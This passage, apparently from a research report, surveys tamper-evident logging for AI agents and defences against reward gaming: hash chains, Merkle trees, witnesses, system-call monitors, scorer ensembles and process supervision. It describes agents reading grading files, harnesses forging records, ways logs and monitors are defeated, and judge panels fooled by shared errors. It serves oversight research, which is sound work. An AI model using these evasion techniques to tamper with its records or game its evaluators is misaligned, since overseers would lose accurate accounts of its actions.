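
A *consistency proof* shows that the keeper has only added to the log. Suppose an auditor saved the root *ab* when the log had two entries, and it now has four. The keeper sends *cd*, and the auditor checks that H(*ab* ‖ *cd*) equals the new root. If the keeper has edited or dropped entry 2 since the auditor saved *ab*, the check fails. Other lengths can require a few more hashes, but the number grows only logarithmically with the log's size.

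Crosby and Wallach call their version of this structure a *history tree*. They report that their prototype handled more than 1,750 new events or 8,000 audits per second. *Right to History* (2026) reports that a proof from a log of 80 million events takes only 3 KB.

### Certificate Transparency

The best-known use of Merkle trees for logging is Certificate Transparency, which protects web browsing. Browsers use certificates to check that an encryption key belongs to a particular website. If a certificate authority, a company that issues these certificates, gives one to the wrong party, that party can impersonate the site. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities enter the certificates they issue in public logs, where site owners can look for any they never requested.

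*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2021, describes rules that let anyone audit both certificate authorities and the logs themselves. A log issues a signed timestamp for a certificate, and anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the log includes the certificate. A draft of the document notes that failure to supply this proof is evidence against the log.

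A Merkle tree can't reveal a certificate that nobody logged. Certificate Transparency addresses this by having browsers refuse certificates that don't appear in a log, so an authority can't skip the log and still issue a working certificate. Most of an AI agent's actions take effect whether or not anyone records them, so agent logs lack this protection unless a designer adds it.

### Who holds the root

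A tamper-evident log is weaker than a *tamper-proof* one, which prevents changes. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes tamper-proof systems that either isolate the log with special processor features or send each event to storage that nobody can overwrite. These systems need special hardware and can slow a computer considerably. Tamper-evident logs run on ordinary machines, but if an agent deletes one, the auditor can only detect the missing entries, not recover them.

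Even detecting tampering requires someone outside the agent's control to hold the root hash. If the agent controls the log and every saved hash, it can edit an entry, recompute the hashes from that point on and leave a valid chain.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested how much each layer adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions at ten positions. The last row of the table shows a *fork*, in which the keeper maintains two versions of the log that share a beginning and then differ.

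| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, Merkle trees and outside root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later hash covered it. This matters because an agent gaming a metric may try to hide its most recent action. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a chain computed with a secret key exposed all 500 attempts to alter it, but none of the five kinds of attack tested removed the final entry.

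A secret key protects a log only while the agent doesn't have the key. The system of Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues replaces the key after every entry and overwrites the old one, so an attacker who takes over the machine can't re-sign earlier entries. This doesn't protect entries written after the takeover.

The flight recorder publishes a root for every 100 events on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. An attacker can still rewrite the newest entries until the next root is published, which takes about 100 seconds at one event per second. A blockchain is mainly useful when organisations in a dispute have no third party they both trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. *Mandato* (2026) proposes having an accredited timestamping service seal the roots instead, which would create a presumption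 under EU law that the sealed data is intact.

### Witnesses against two histories

Suppose a contractor keeps the log of an agent it is selling. The contractor shows the customer a version without entry 2 and shows the regulator the full version. Each version has a valid signed root and passes every inclusion and consistency check, so neither reader alone can detect that there are two versions. If they compare roots for the same number of entries, they will find two different roots signed by the contractor, which proves the fraud.

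Readers may never compare roots with each other, so independent *witnesses* can do it for them. Each witness stores the last root it signed, and signs a new one only after the keeper supplies a consistency proof linking the two. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers accept a root only if at least three have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both. The contractor therefore can't get both sides of a fork accepted unless it corrupts a witness or causes one to make a mistake. Witnesses that all work for the contractor, or run on one machine that the agent can break into, add very little protection.

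### False and missing entries

These measures protect an entry only from the moment someone writes it, so the log also preserves entries that were false to begin with.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a hash chain does not detect records that were false when they were written. They modified the *harness* of aider, a coding tool. A harness is the program that passes messages between a model and its tools, and it usually writes the log. The modified harness wrote false records as it ran and put a hash chain over them. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

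Entries can also go missing by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and asks the model for a single call, but records neither the rejected reply nor its own request. With one model, SWE-agent dropped replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 ordinary runs, and each log looked complete.

Careful reading often fails to reveal that such a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, then asked models and human readers whether the altered and original records had been changed. The most accurate model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. A majority of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

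Completeness therefore needs its own evidence, separate from evidence of integrity, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao, 2026) argues. In Zhao's constructed example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in the chat window. The mail gateway, which every outgoing message must pass through, recorded the delivery, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval on file. The firm's claim would be false even if the agent's log were fully intact.

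The gateway could also check for an approval before it sends any email, much as browsers check certificates. This works only if the agent has no other way to send a message.

A log may also record an action in too little detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes the share of relevant actions that appear in a log from the amount of usable detail about each. If an entry shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the result, an auditor can't tell whether the agent looked up documentation or the answer key.

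A tamper-evident log doesn't deter tampering if nobody reads it. As with randomized audits, deterrence depends on the chance of detection, which is zero for an unread log however good the cryptography is. Crosby and Wallach made the related point that log-keepers have little to fear from proofs that no auditor asks for.

### Who writes the log

An AI agent's actions can leave several records at different levels of the system:

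| Record | Writer | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final report | The model | What the model says it did | Anything the model leaves out or gets wrong |
| Trajectory | The harness | Messages and tool calls | What a program did after the agent started it |
| Model traffic | A relay between harness and model | Requests and replies | Actions on the computer |
| System record | A monitor in the operating system | Programs, files and network connections | What the model was trying to do |

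Developers mostly see the first of these. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final reports with logged tool calls in 5,115 real sessions with coding agents. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Summaries are meant to leave some things out, but the share mentioned was no different in sessions where the developer later had to correct the agent, so developers could not treat a sparse report as a warning sign.

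The trajectory has more detail, but a single line in it can represent many actions. If an agent runs a script that opens 50 files and contacts a website, the trajectory may show only the command that started the script. The file log in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment was incomplete in a similar way.

In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) instead record *system calls*, the requests through which every program asks the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. They ran three recent models on 77 tasks, three times each. Among the tasks whose three runs all passed the tests, the agent had read the benchmark's grading files in 7% of cases and done things unrelated to the task in 18%, neither of which was visible in the test scores. An auditor can start with the runs where the agent read a grading file, though reading the file doesn't prove that the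 agent copied from it.

Files can also carry information between otherwise unconnected programs, such as when an agent saves an answer to disk and another process reads it later. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows such chains by marking every file that an agent's process writes and every process that then reads it. In the paper's test, this reconstructed a chain of events missing from the application's own trace.

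These monitors still depend on the operating system. Cui and colleagues assume that the agent has not taken control of the operating system's kernel, or core. Some older loggers also queue events briefly before securing them, and Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues warn that an attacker can alter the queue during that delay.

Dai and colleagues used a process outside the harness to keep a ledger of all traffic with the model and to log which programs ran and which files changed. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission from the record, and anything found only in the record was a fabrication or a rewrite.

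With rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. It wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records as altered, though it did find SWE-agent's missing replies in 15 of them. On an earlier set, it caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 originals until the researchers added exemptions for harmless differences. The low false alarm rate therefore depends on knowing how each harness normally writes its records.

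A model with access to the rules then tried to get false entries past the comparison. It failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text but succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record. One line of the program was then changed so that each real message could count as evidence for only one entry, and in a second round reusing sentences no longer worked.

In the hardest case, a modified harness changed a failed test into a pass before the result reached the model or the record. The traffic ledger then contained the false result too, and comparing two records helps only if the same false result doesn't reach both. But the operating system had recorded that the test program ended with an error, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where it happened.

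Such arrangements are still rare. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them.

### What logging costs

The cryptography itself takes little time or storage. The flight recorder needed about 48 microseconds to record a typical event, compared with 20 for a plain log, and 512 bytes of storage instead of 272. These figures come mostly from simulated workloads. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that, at 512 bytes per record, a run with a thousand records takes up half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte.

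Watching the operating system doesn't have to add much running time. Agent-Warden lengthened running times by 0.2–3.5%, and Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown. Dai and colleagues' ledger took 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, largely because it kept every version of files that two harnesses rewrote at each step.

Losing events under heavy load is a bigger problem. In stress tests by Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, existing loggers lost 31–98% of events, while their own lost almost none. An agent might exploit this weakness by hiding a suspicious action in a burst of harmless ones, so buyers should ask how many events a logger loses under heavy load as well as how fast it is on average.

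### Logging duties in EU law

The EU's AI Act will require systems that it classifies as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system is on the market. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, they must at least record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

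Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, set two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and education
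- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts

High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A coding agent working on a benchmark is not a listed use, so most gaming in AI evaluations will be recorded only if developers choose to log it.

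Article 12 requires neither a tamper-evident log nor an independent writer. A provider could apparently meet it with an ordinary file that its own software writes and can later change. A current IETF draft on permissions for AI agents requires audit records to be tamper-evident, but as Zhao notes, the draft creates no legal duty.

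## Several measures against neglected goals and flawed scorers

Even with a complete log of a coding agent's work, someone still has to score the work's quality, and a single score can fail in two ways. It may leave out part of the goal, as when code is scored only by a test suite, which doesn't measure readability. Or the scorer may make mistakes that the agent can exploit, as when a model judge overrates long answers.

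Adding a measure can help with neglected goals, but only if it covers something the old measure left out. It can also help with a flawed scorer, even if it covers the same thing, as long as its errors are different.

### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain neglect as a problem of divided attention. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Suppose a teacher divides the working day between basic skills, which a test measures, and creative thinking, which it doesn't. The teacher earns

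wage = fixed pay + *a* × test result

In the simplest version, an hour of teaching basic skills is as tiring as an hour of teaching creative thinking, but only time spent on basic skills raises the teacher's pay. However small *a* is, the teacher does best by spending every hour on basic skills. An agent will divide its time between two tasks only if an extra hour on each pays the same, so if one task pays nothing, the other must pay nothing too.

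Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will work up to a certain number of hours without extra pay and don't mind how they divide them, so the teacher still works when *a* is zero, and the school can ask for some of each task. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, a fixed wage is the best contract of this form, even if the measure is accurate and the agent doesn't mind risk. They use this result to explain why home builders rarely get a bonus for finishing on time, since a builder who hurries may skimp on details that the owner can't easily check.

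Usually the tasks compete only in part. Let *B*₁ be the value of an extra hour on the measured task and *B*₂ the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one. Let *s* be the time the agent takes away from the unmeasured task for each hour it adds to the measured one. If the measure is exact, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula reduces to

best reward per hour = *B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂

With *B*₁ = 10, *B*₂ = 15 and *s* = 0.4, the best reward is 4, although the measured work is worth 10. With *s* = 0.8 it is −2, so the employer should offer no reward. If the two tasks help each other, *s* is negative and the reward should be higher than 10.

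### Follow-up patients at an eye hospital

In the early 2000s, English hospitals had to meet targets for how long patients waited for a first outpatient appointment, but no target covered follow-up appointments. A senior doctor at Bristol Eye Hospital told a House of Commons committee, which reported in 2003, that the hospital had met its target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. At times it cancelled over 1,000 a month, and some patients waited 20 months longer than planned. Over two years, staff recorded 25 patients who had lost vision because of the delays, most of them with glaucoma or diabetes. The doctor thought the true number was higher.

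New patients really were seen sooner, so an audit of the reported waiting times would have found them correct. A second measure, the number of late follow-ups, would have helped. The hospital already knew when each follow-up was due, so it could have counted the late ones easily and fairly accurately.

### When a weaker reward beats another measure

Creative thinking is much harder to measure than late appointments. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a noisy measure makes the agent's pay unpredictable, and an agent who dislikes risk wants compensation of

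½ × *r* × *a*² × (variance of the measure's error)

where *r* is the strength of that dislike. If the typical error of a creativity score is five times that of the maths test, the same reward rate costs 25 times as much in compensation. The employer can't avoid this by giving the creativity score a token weight, because when the tasks compete fully the agent will do both only if they pay equally.

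Adding a measure can also draw more effort away from whatever remains unmeasured. If an evaluator starts scoring a coding agent's work for readability as well as for passing tests, the agent has two reasons to spend less effort on security. Weakening the reward for passing tests leaves the agent with less reason to neglect any unscored part of the work, including parts nobody has thought of, but it also leads the agent to put less effort into the tests.

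Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with strong rewards, and the rest to another, with weaker rewards. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for creative work, so that neither can neglect one kind of work for the other.

The case for weak rewards depends on the agent doing some unmeasured work without being rewarded for it. A language model may do this to some extent, because it starts reinforcement learning with habits from earlier training that no test rewards, such as writing comments in its code. Strong training on test results could gradually erase those habits. But if the model never had a habit of checking for security flaws, weakening the reward for tests won't create one.

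### What a second scorer adds

Suppose a measure covers the right thing, but its scorer sometimes passes gamed work. If an evaluator uses two checks that each miss 10% of gaming, and their errors are independent, the second check catches 90% of what the first missed, so only 1% of gaming gets past both.

Checks often fail on the same cases, however. If each misses a share *m* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

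share that both miss = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

The first term is the probability that both checks miss if their errors are independent, and the second is the covariance of those errors. With *m* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, the probability that both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second check then catches 45% of the gaming that the first one misses, compared with 90% if the errors were independent.

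A similar rule applies to numerical scores. If *n* scorers each have error variance σ² and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the error of their average has variance

σ² × (1/*n* + *ρ* × (*n* − 1)/*n*)

This follows from adding the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, then dividing by *n*². As *n* grows, the variance falls toward *ρ*σ². With a correlation of 0.5, two scorers reduce the variance to 75% of a single scorer's, five reduce it to 60%, and no number of scorers can reduce it below 50%.

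One can also express this as the number of independent scorers that would do equally well:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

This can never exceed 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand scorers are worth less than two independent ones.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives a limit on how far scores mislead when someone generates *K* answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the averaged error has variance *v* and roughly normal tails, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most about √(2*v* ln *K*) on average. This limit is 3.0 for one scorer with variance 1 and 100 answers, and 3.3 for five such scorers with correlation 0.5 and 10,000 answers. Generating enough answers can therefore cancel out the benefit of the extra scorers.

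They also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives 8 to an answer worth 5, the scores look the same as those of an answer worth 8. Disagreement among the judges reveals only the errors they don't share, so finding the shared ones takes outside evidence, such as running the code. One extra judge is not enough, because that judge's mistakes look the same as errors shared by the whole panel.

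### Combining the scores

An evaluator with several scores needs a rule for turning them into one decision. The table applies five such rules to three scorers. The honest answer is worth 4, and the two gamed answers are worth less.

| Rule | Honest answer: 4, 4, 4 | One scorer fooled: 9, 3, 3 | All scorers fooled: 9, 9, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Minimum | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Average minus half the variance | 4 | 1 | 9 |
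| Every score must reach 4 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| One scorer drawn at random afterwards | 4 | 9 or 3, averaging 5 | 9 |

*Averaging* scores reduces random error, but one badly fooled scorer can still lift a gamed answer above an honest one. *Taking the minimum* prevents this as long as at least one scorer isn't fooled. It also stops an agent from making up for a neglected goal by doing very well on another. A repair that scores 10 for passing tests and 2 for readability averages 6, but its minimum is 2. The scores must be on a common scale, or the minimum will just be the harshest scorer's score.

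*Requiring every check to pass* has the same strength, but rejects more honest work. If each of five independent checks wrongly rejects 5% of good repairs, together they reject 23%. Correlated checks reject fewer good repairs, but also miss more gaming.

*Drawing the weights at random* after the work is done gives an agent that cares only about its average score the same incentives as plain averaging, if each measure is equally likely to count. The draw makes a difference when the agent has to reach a threshold. Suppose a pupil has ten hours to study two subjects, needs four hours on a subject to pass it, and will be examined in one of them, chosen at random. Studying only one subject gives a 50% chance of passing, while spending five hours on each guarantees a pass. Reinforcement learning responds mainly to average rewards, so random weights would probably train a model much as the average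 does, but with more noise.

### Ensembles of reward models

In 2023, two groups tested whether an *ensemble* of several *reward models*, which predict people's preferences during training, was harder to exploit than a single model.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement. They trained ensembles of five small reward models on its preferences, then optimised answers against the ensemble and checked them with the large model. In one version they reversed 25% of the preferences, because human raters often disagree.

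Coste and colleagues used an ensemble of scorers to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. Ranking answers by their minimum score, or by their average score with a penalty for variance, prevented any decline in true quality. Ranking by the plain average did not prevent a decline when the preferences were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two more cautious rules also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model. Without an ensemble, that penalty had to be 20 times larger and noticeably reduced quality.

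*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. The study used real human preferences and compared two kinds of ensemble of reward models. In the first, the five members shared their initial training and differed only in the random seed of the final stage, as in the experiment by Coste and colleagues. In the second, the members also differed in their initial training. On a summarisation task, an evaluating model preferred the summaries selected by a single reward model to ordinary ones 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for the first kind of ensemble and 90% for the second.

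But every member could still make the same mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Training a model to write better summaries doubled their length. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led the model to leave out numbers, which reduced the risk of errors but made the summaries less useful.

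The rule for combining scorers seems to matter less than the choice of scorers. Eisenstein and colleagues found small differences between rules, though the minimum generally did worse than the others. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for combining five judges of maths answers, and none selected significantly more correct answers than the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so their test could easily have missed a modest difference.

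### Errors that training selects

Evaluators usually measure how correlated their scorers are on ordinary work, but training can raise the correlation without changing the scorers. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to game a task and an agent uses each equally often. Each of two scorers misses 100 of them, and 10 get past both, so the scorers' errors are uncorrelated. If the agent earns reward only by passing both, training reinforces only those 10 ways. Once they make up half of the agent's gaming, with the rest still spread evenly over the other 990, the correlation between the scorers' errors is about 0.8, and the two together miss 50% of gaming instead of 1%.

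Reward models learn from ordinary answers, but training can push the model they score towards answers unlike any of those. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models in an ensemble then often extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their scores agree even though none of them was trained on similar answers.

Training has the opposite effect on scorers it doesn't use. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model against one reward model, agreement between reward models fell. A developer with five scorers may therefore do better to train on four and hold out the fifth as a test, although the fifth can't reveal errors it shares with the others.

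Later work found the same problem with language models as judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve school maths problems, using the average verdict of four different models, including the one being trained, as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

Training with a panel of judges can also make a model neglect part of its task. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Belgrade for Yugoslavia. Of the 750 training questions, only 12 were of this kind and answered correctly. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of those answers, and after training the two models refused to name 85% and 95%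 of the former capitals they had known.

The models still knew the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" in runs with single judges, the models gave the right answer for at least 90% of the capitals they had been refusing to name. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate didn't reveal the problem. Finding it required counting refusals separately for each kind of question.

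### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use judges from several companies, hoping their mistakes will differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards with 71 and 349 models. On the smaller one, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company were more likely to share wrong answers, but so were highly accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

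More recent studies measured how this affects panels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three companies' models, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) included panels of repeated votes from one model. The last column of the table shows the effective number calculated with the formula.

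| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number of scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three leading judges from three companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Three companies' models as forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Five votes from one Qwen3 model (*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*) | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |

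For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Agreement within such a panel is much weaker evidence than it appears. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors are debatable, because people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

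Obvious fixes did little. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and so did keeping only the best judge from each family. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a statistical model of each judge's errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. (One weighting based on the correlations did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority on another.)

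The best single model can be more accurate than a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer, and voting provided no way to identify which minority was right.

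A panel's accuracy matters as well as its independence. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading judges with five small open ones and got a panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. On one dataset, it chose the right response 91.5% of the time, while the three leading judges from different companies, equivalent to only 1.4, did so 93.3% of the time. On another dataset, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. The effective number of judges compares a panel with its own members, so a panel of poor judges can have a high one. An accurate panel with shared errors may still be the worse defence against an agent that searches for those errors.

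A low average correlation can be misleading too. Hossain and colleagues simulated a flaw shared by some of the judges by switching the correct label on some pairs away from the response those judges had strongly backed. As the share of switched labels rose from 5% to 20%, the accuracy of decisions with at least 75% support fell from 90% to 79%. Yet by 20% the correlation between votes had fallen from its original 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent.

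A more direct test is to give the scorers known examples of gaming and record which scorers miss each one. Three judges all passing the same padded answer matters more than their average correlation on ordinary answers. Training changes which kinds of gaming an agent uses, so an evaluator has to repeat the test with examples from the trained agent.

### Three exams and one way to cheat

Suppose a school's rating depends only on maths, and the authorities add reading and science exams to reduce neglect of those subjects. The school's own teachers supervise all three exams and can change pupils' answers afterwards. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test. If cheating adds 15 points to each exam, it adds 15 points to both the average and the minimum. The school passes every exam, and drawing the weights at random doesn't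 help, because every subject's score is inflated by the same amount.

The extra exams make the false gain look more convincing. If a school's result on one exam varies by about 6 points from year to year, a gain of 15 is 2.5 times the usual variation. If the three exams vary independently, their average varies by only about 3.5 points, so the same gain is 4.3 times the usual variation. A statistician who treated the three subjects as independent evidence would therefore be more confident in the gain, even though it is equally false.

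The exams test different things, which helps against neglect, but someone could falsify them all in the same way. The authorities could guard against this by sending outside supervisors and having another school mark the papers, even if they kept only the maths exam. A coding benchmark has the same weakness if it scores correctness, speed and security with three programs in a folder the agent can write to. The agent can falsify all three scores with one edit, and a fourth program in the same folder would be no safer.

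## Process supervision against right answers by invalid methods

Adding more scores for the finished work does not help when the result looks right and only the method was wrong. The agent that passed every test after wrongly blaming the time zone for a date error would also pass a second test suite built on the same cases. To catch the mistake, an evaluator has to examine how the agent reached its result.

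*Outcome supervision* scores only the result. *Process supervision* judges or rewards the steps as well. People use the second term for three different practices:

- *Rewarding correct steps.* The evaluator marks each step right or wrong, so the false diagnosis loses credit even though the tests pass.
- *Disqualifying forbidden steps.* The evaluator looks only for prohibited actions, such as downloading the published fix, and lets a wrong diagnosis go.
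- *Approving steps in advance.* When the agent proposes the time-zone change, the evaluator estimates how useful it will be. Training uses this estimate and ignores whether the step later paid off.

| Practice | Gaming it can counter | Gaming it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding correct steps | Invalid methods, and check overfitting that shows in the steps | Steps written to impress the judge |
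| Disqualifying forbidden steps | Answer copying, tampering and check overfitting by known routes | New routes, and bad reasoning that breaks no rule |
| Approving steps in advance | Plans in which an early step sets up an unearned reward later, including some tampering | Gaming within one step, and persuading the approver |

None of these does much to counter test recognition, and they reduce neglect only if whoever judges the steps considers the neglected part of the goal.

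### Wrong steps behind right answers

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses every two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses 6 a day, then reached the right answer, 12, by writing that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplying by two.

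For each model, people checked every step in 200 solutions with right answers to find out how many used invalid methods. The outcome-supervised model had trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The process-supervised model had learned to imitate solutions written by people. Each model then produced 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

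| Training | Method of selection | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

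With majority voting, the two models were almost equally accurate, so nobody could have told from their answers that one made far more mistakes in its reasoning. The size of the difference is uncertain because reviewers often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both reviewers must find a mistake and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

For the process-trained reward model, reviewers saw the problem, the reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. This gave 9,856 labelled steps. The outcome-trained reward model needed no reviewers, because every step in a solution got the label "correct" if the final answer was right. Yet its predictions matched the reviewers' step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier to learn than working out the answer.

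They warn that this may not happen outside mathematics. A wrong step in arithmetic usually spoils the answer, so rewarding right answers also discourages wrong steps. But an assistant may get better ratings by manipulating its users. Coding agents are closer to the assistant's case, since copying the published fix makes the tests more likely to pass.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) used 800,000 labels, about 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues, and a harder collection of problems called MATH. Process supervision gave clearly better answers than outcome supervision, and the process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative set of test problems. The harder problems and extra labels may explain why Uesato and colleagues had found so little difference in accuracy. But the 78% counts right answers, so it doesn't show how many of them were reached through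 faulty steps.

### Step labels that come from outcomes

Few developers can pay experts to label hundreds of thousands of steps. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common substitute. A model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If 7 of 10 continuations succeed, the step scores 0.7.

These labels reintroduce the outcome check. After the mistaken time-zone change, nearly every continuation passes the tests because the change cancels the error in all the tested cases, so the step gets a high score. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, unlike a step in mathematics, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. Someone who buys or builds a step-checker should ask where its labels came from.

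An agent can also exploit a learned step-checker, a risk that *VeriGate* (2026) cautions about when the agent is trained directly on the checker's scores. The checker may work poorly on unfamiliar material, too. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step-scoring models usually fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

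Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each step against a declared contract, such as the input type an operation accepts and the output type it must return. Confident wording can't influence this check, but a wrong diagnosis can still pass if it has the right form.

### How padding beat a step-checker

Measuring the damage from a flawed step-checker is hard because it requires a second judge that is always right. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can be that judge. Access rules determine whether an AI agent's action is allowed or blocked, based on ten features such as the user's role, the destination and any earlier violations. The model is given the case, the rules and the decision, and writes a short explanation. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so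 a program can check them all to calculate which features settled the decision.

Suppose the rule that applies blocks interns from sending passwords to public websites. The role, the contents and the destination together guarantee the decision, whatever the other seven features are, and no two of them would be enough. Arunkumar and colleagues call such a set a *minimal sufficient reason*. A decision can have several. They score an explanation on two quantities:

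precision = share of the cited features that belong to any minimal sufficient reason

recall = largest share of any one minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites

exact reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score also includes penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites only the three features in the example gets 1. One that cites those three and five irrelevant ones has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so its reward falls to 0.55.

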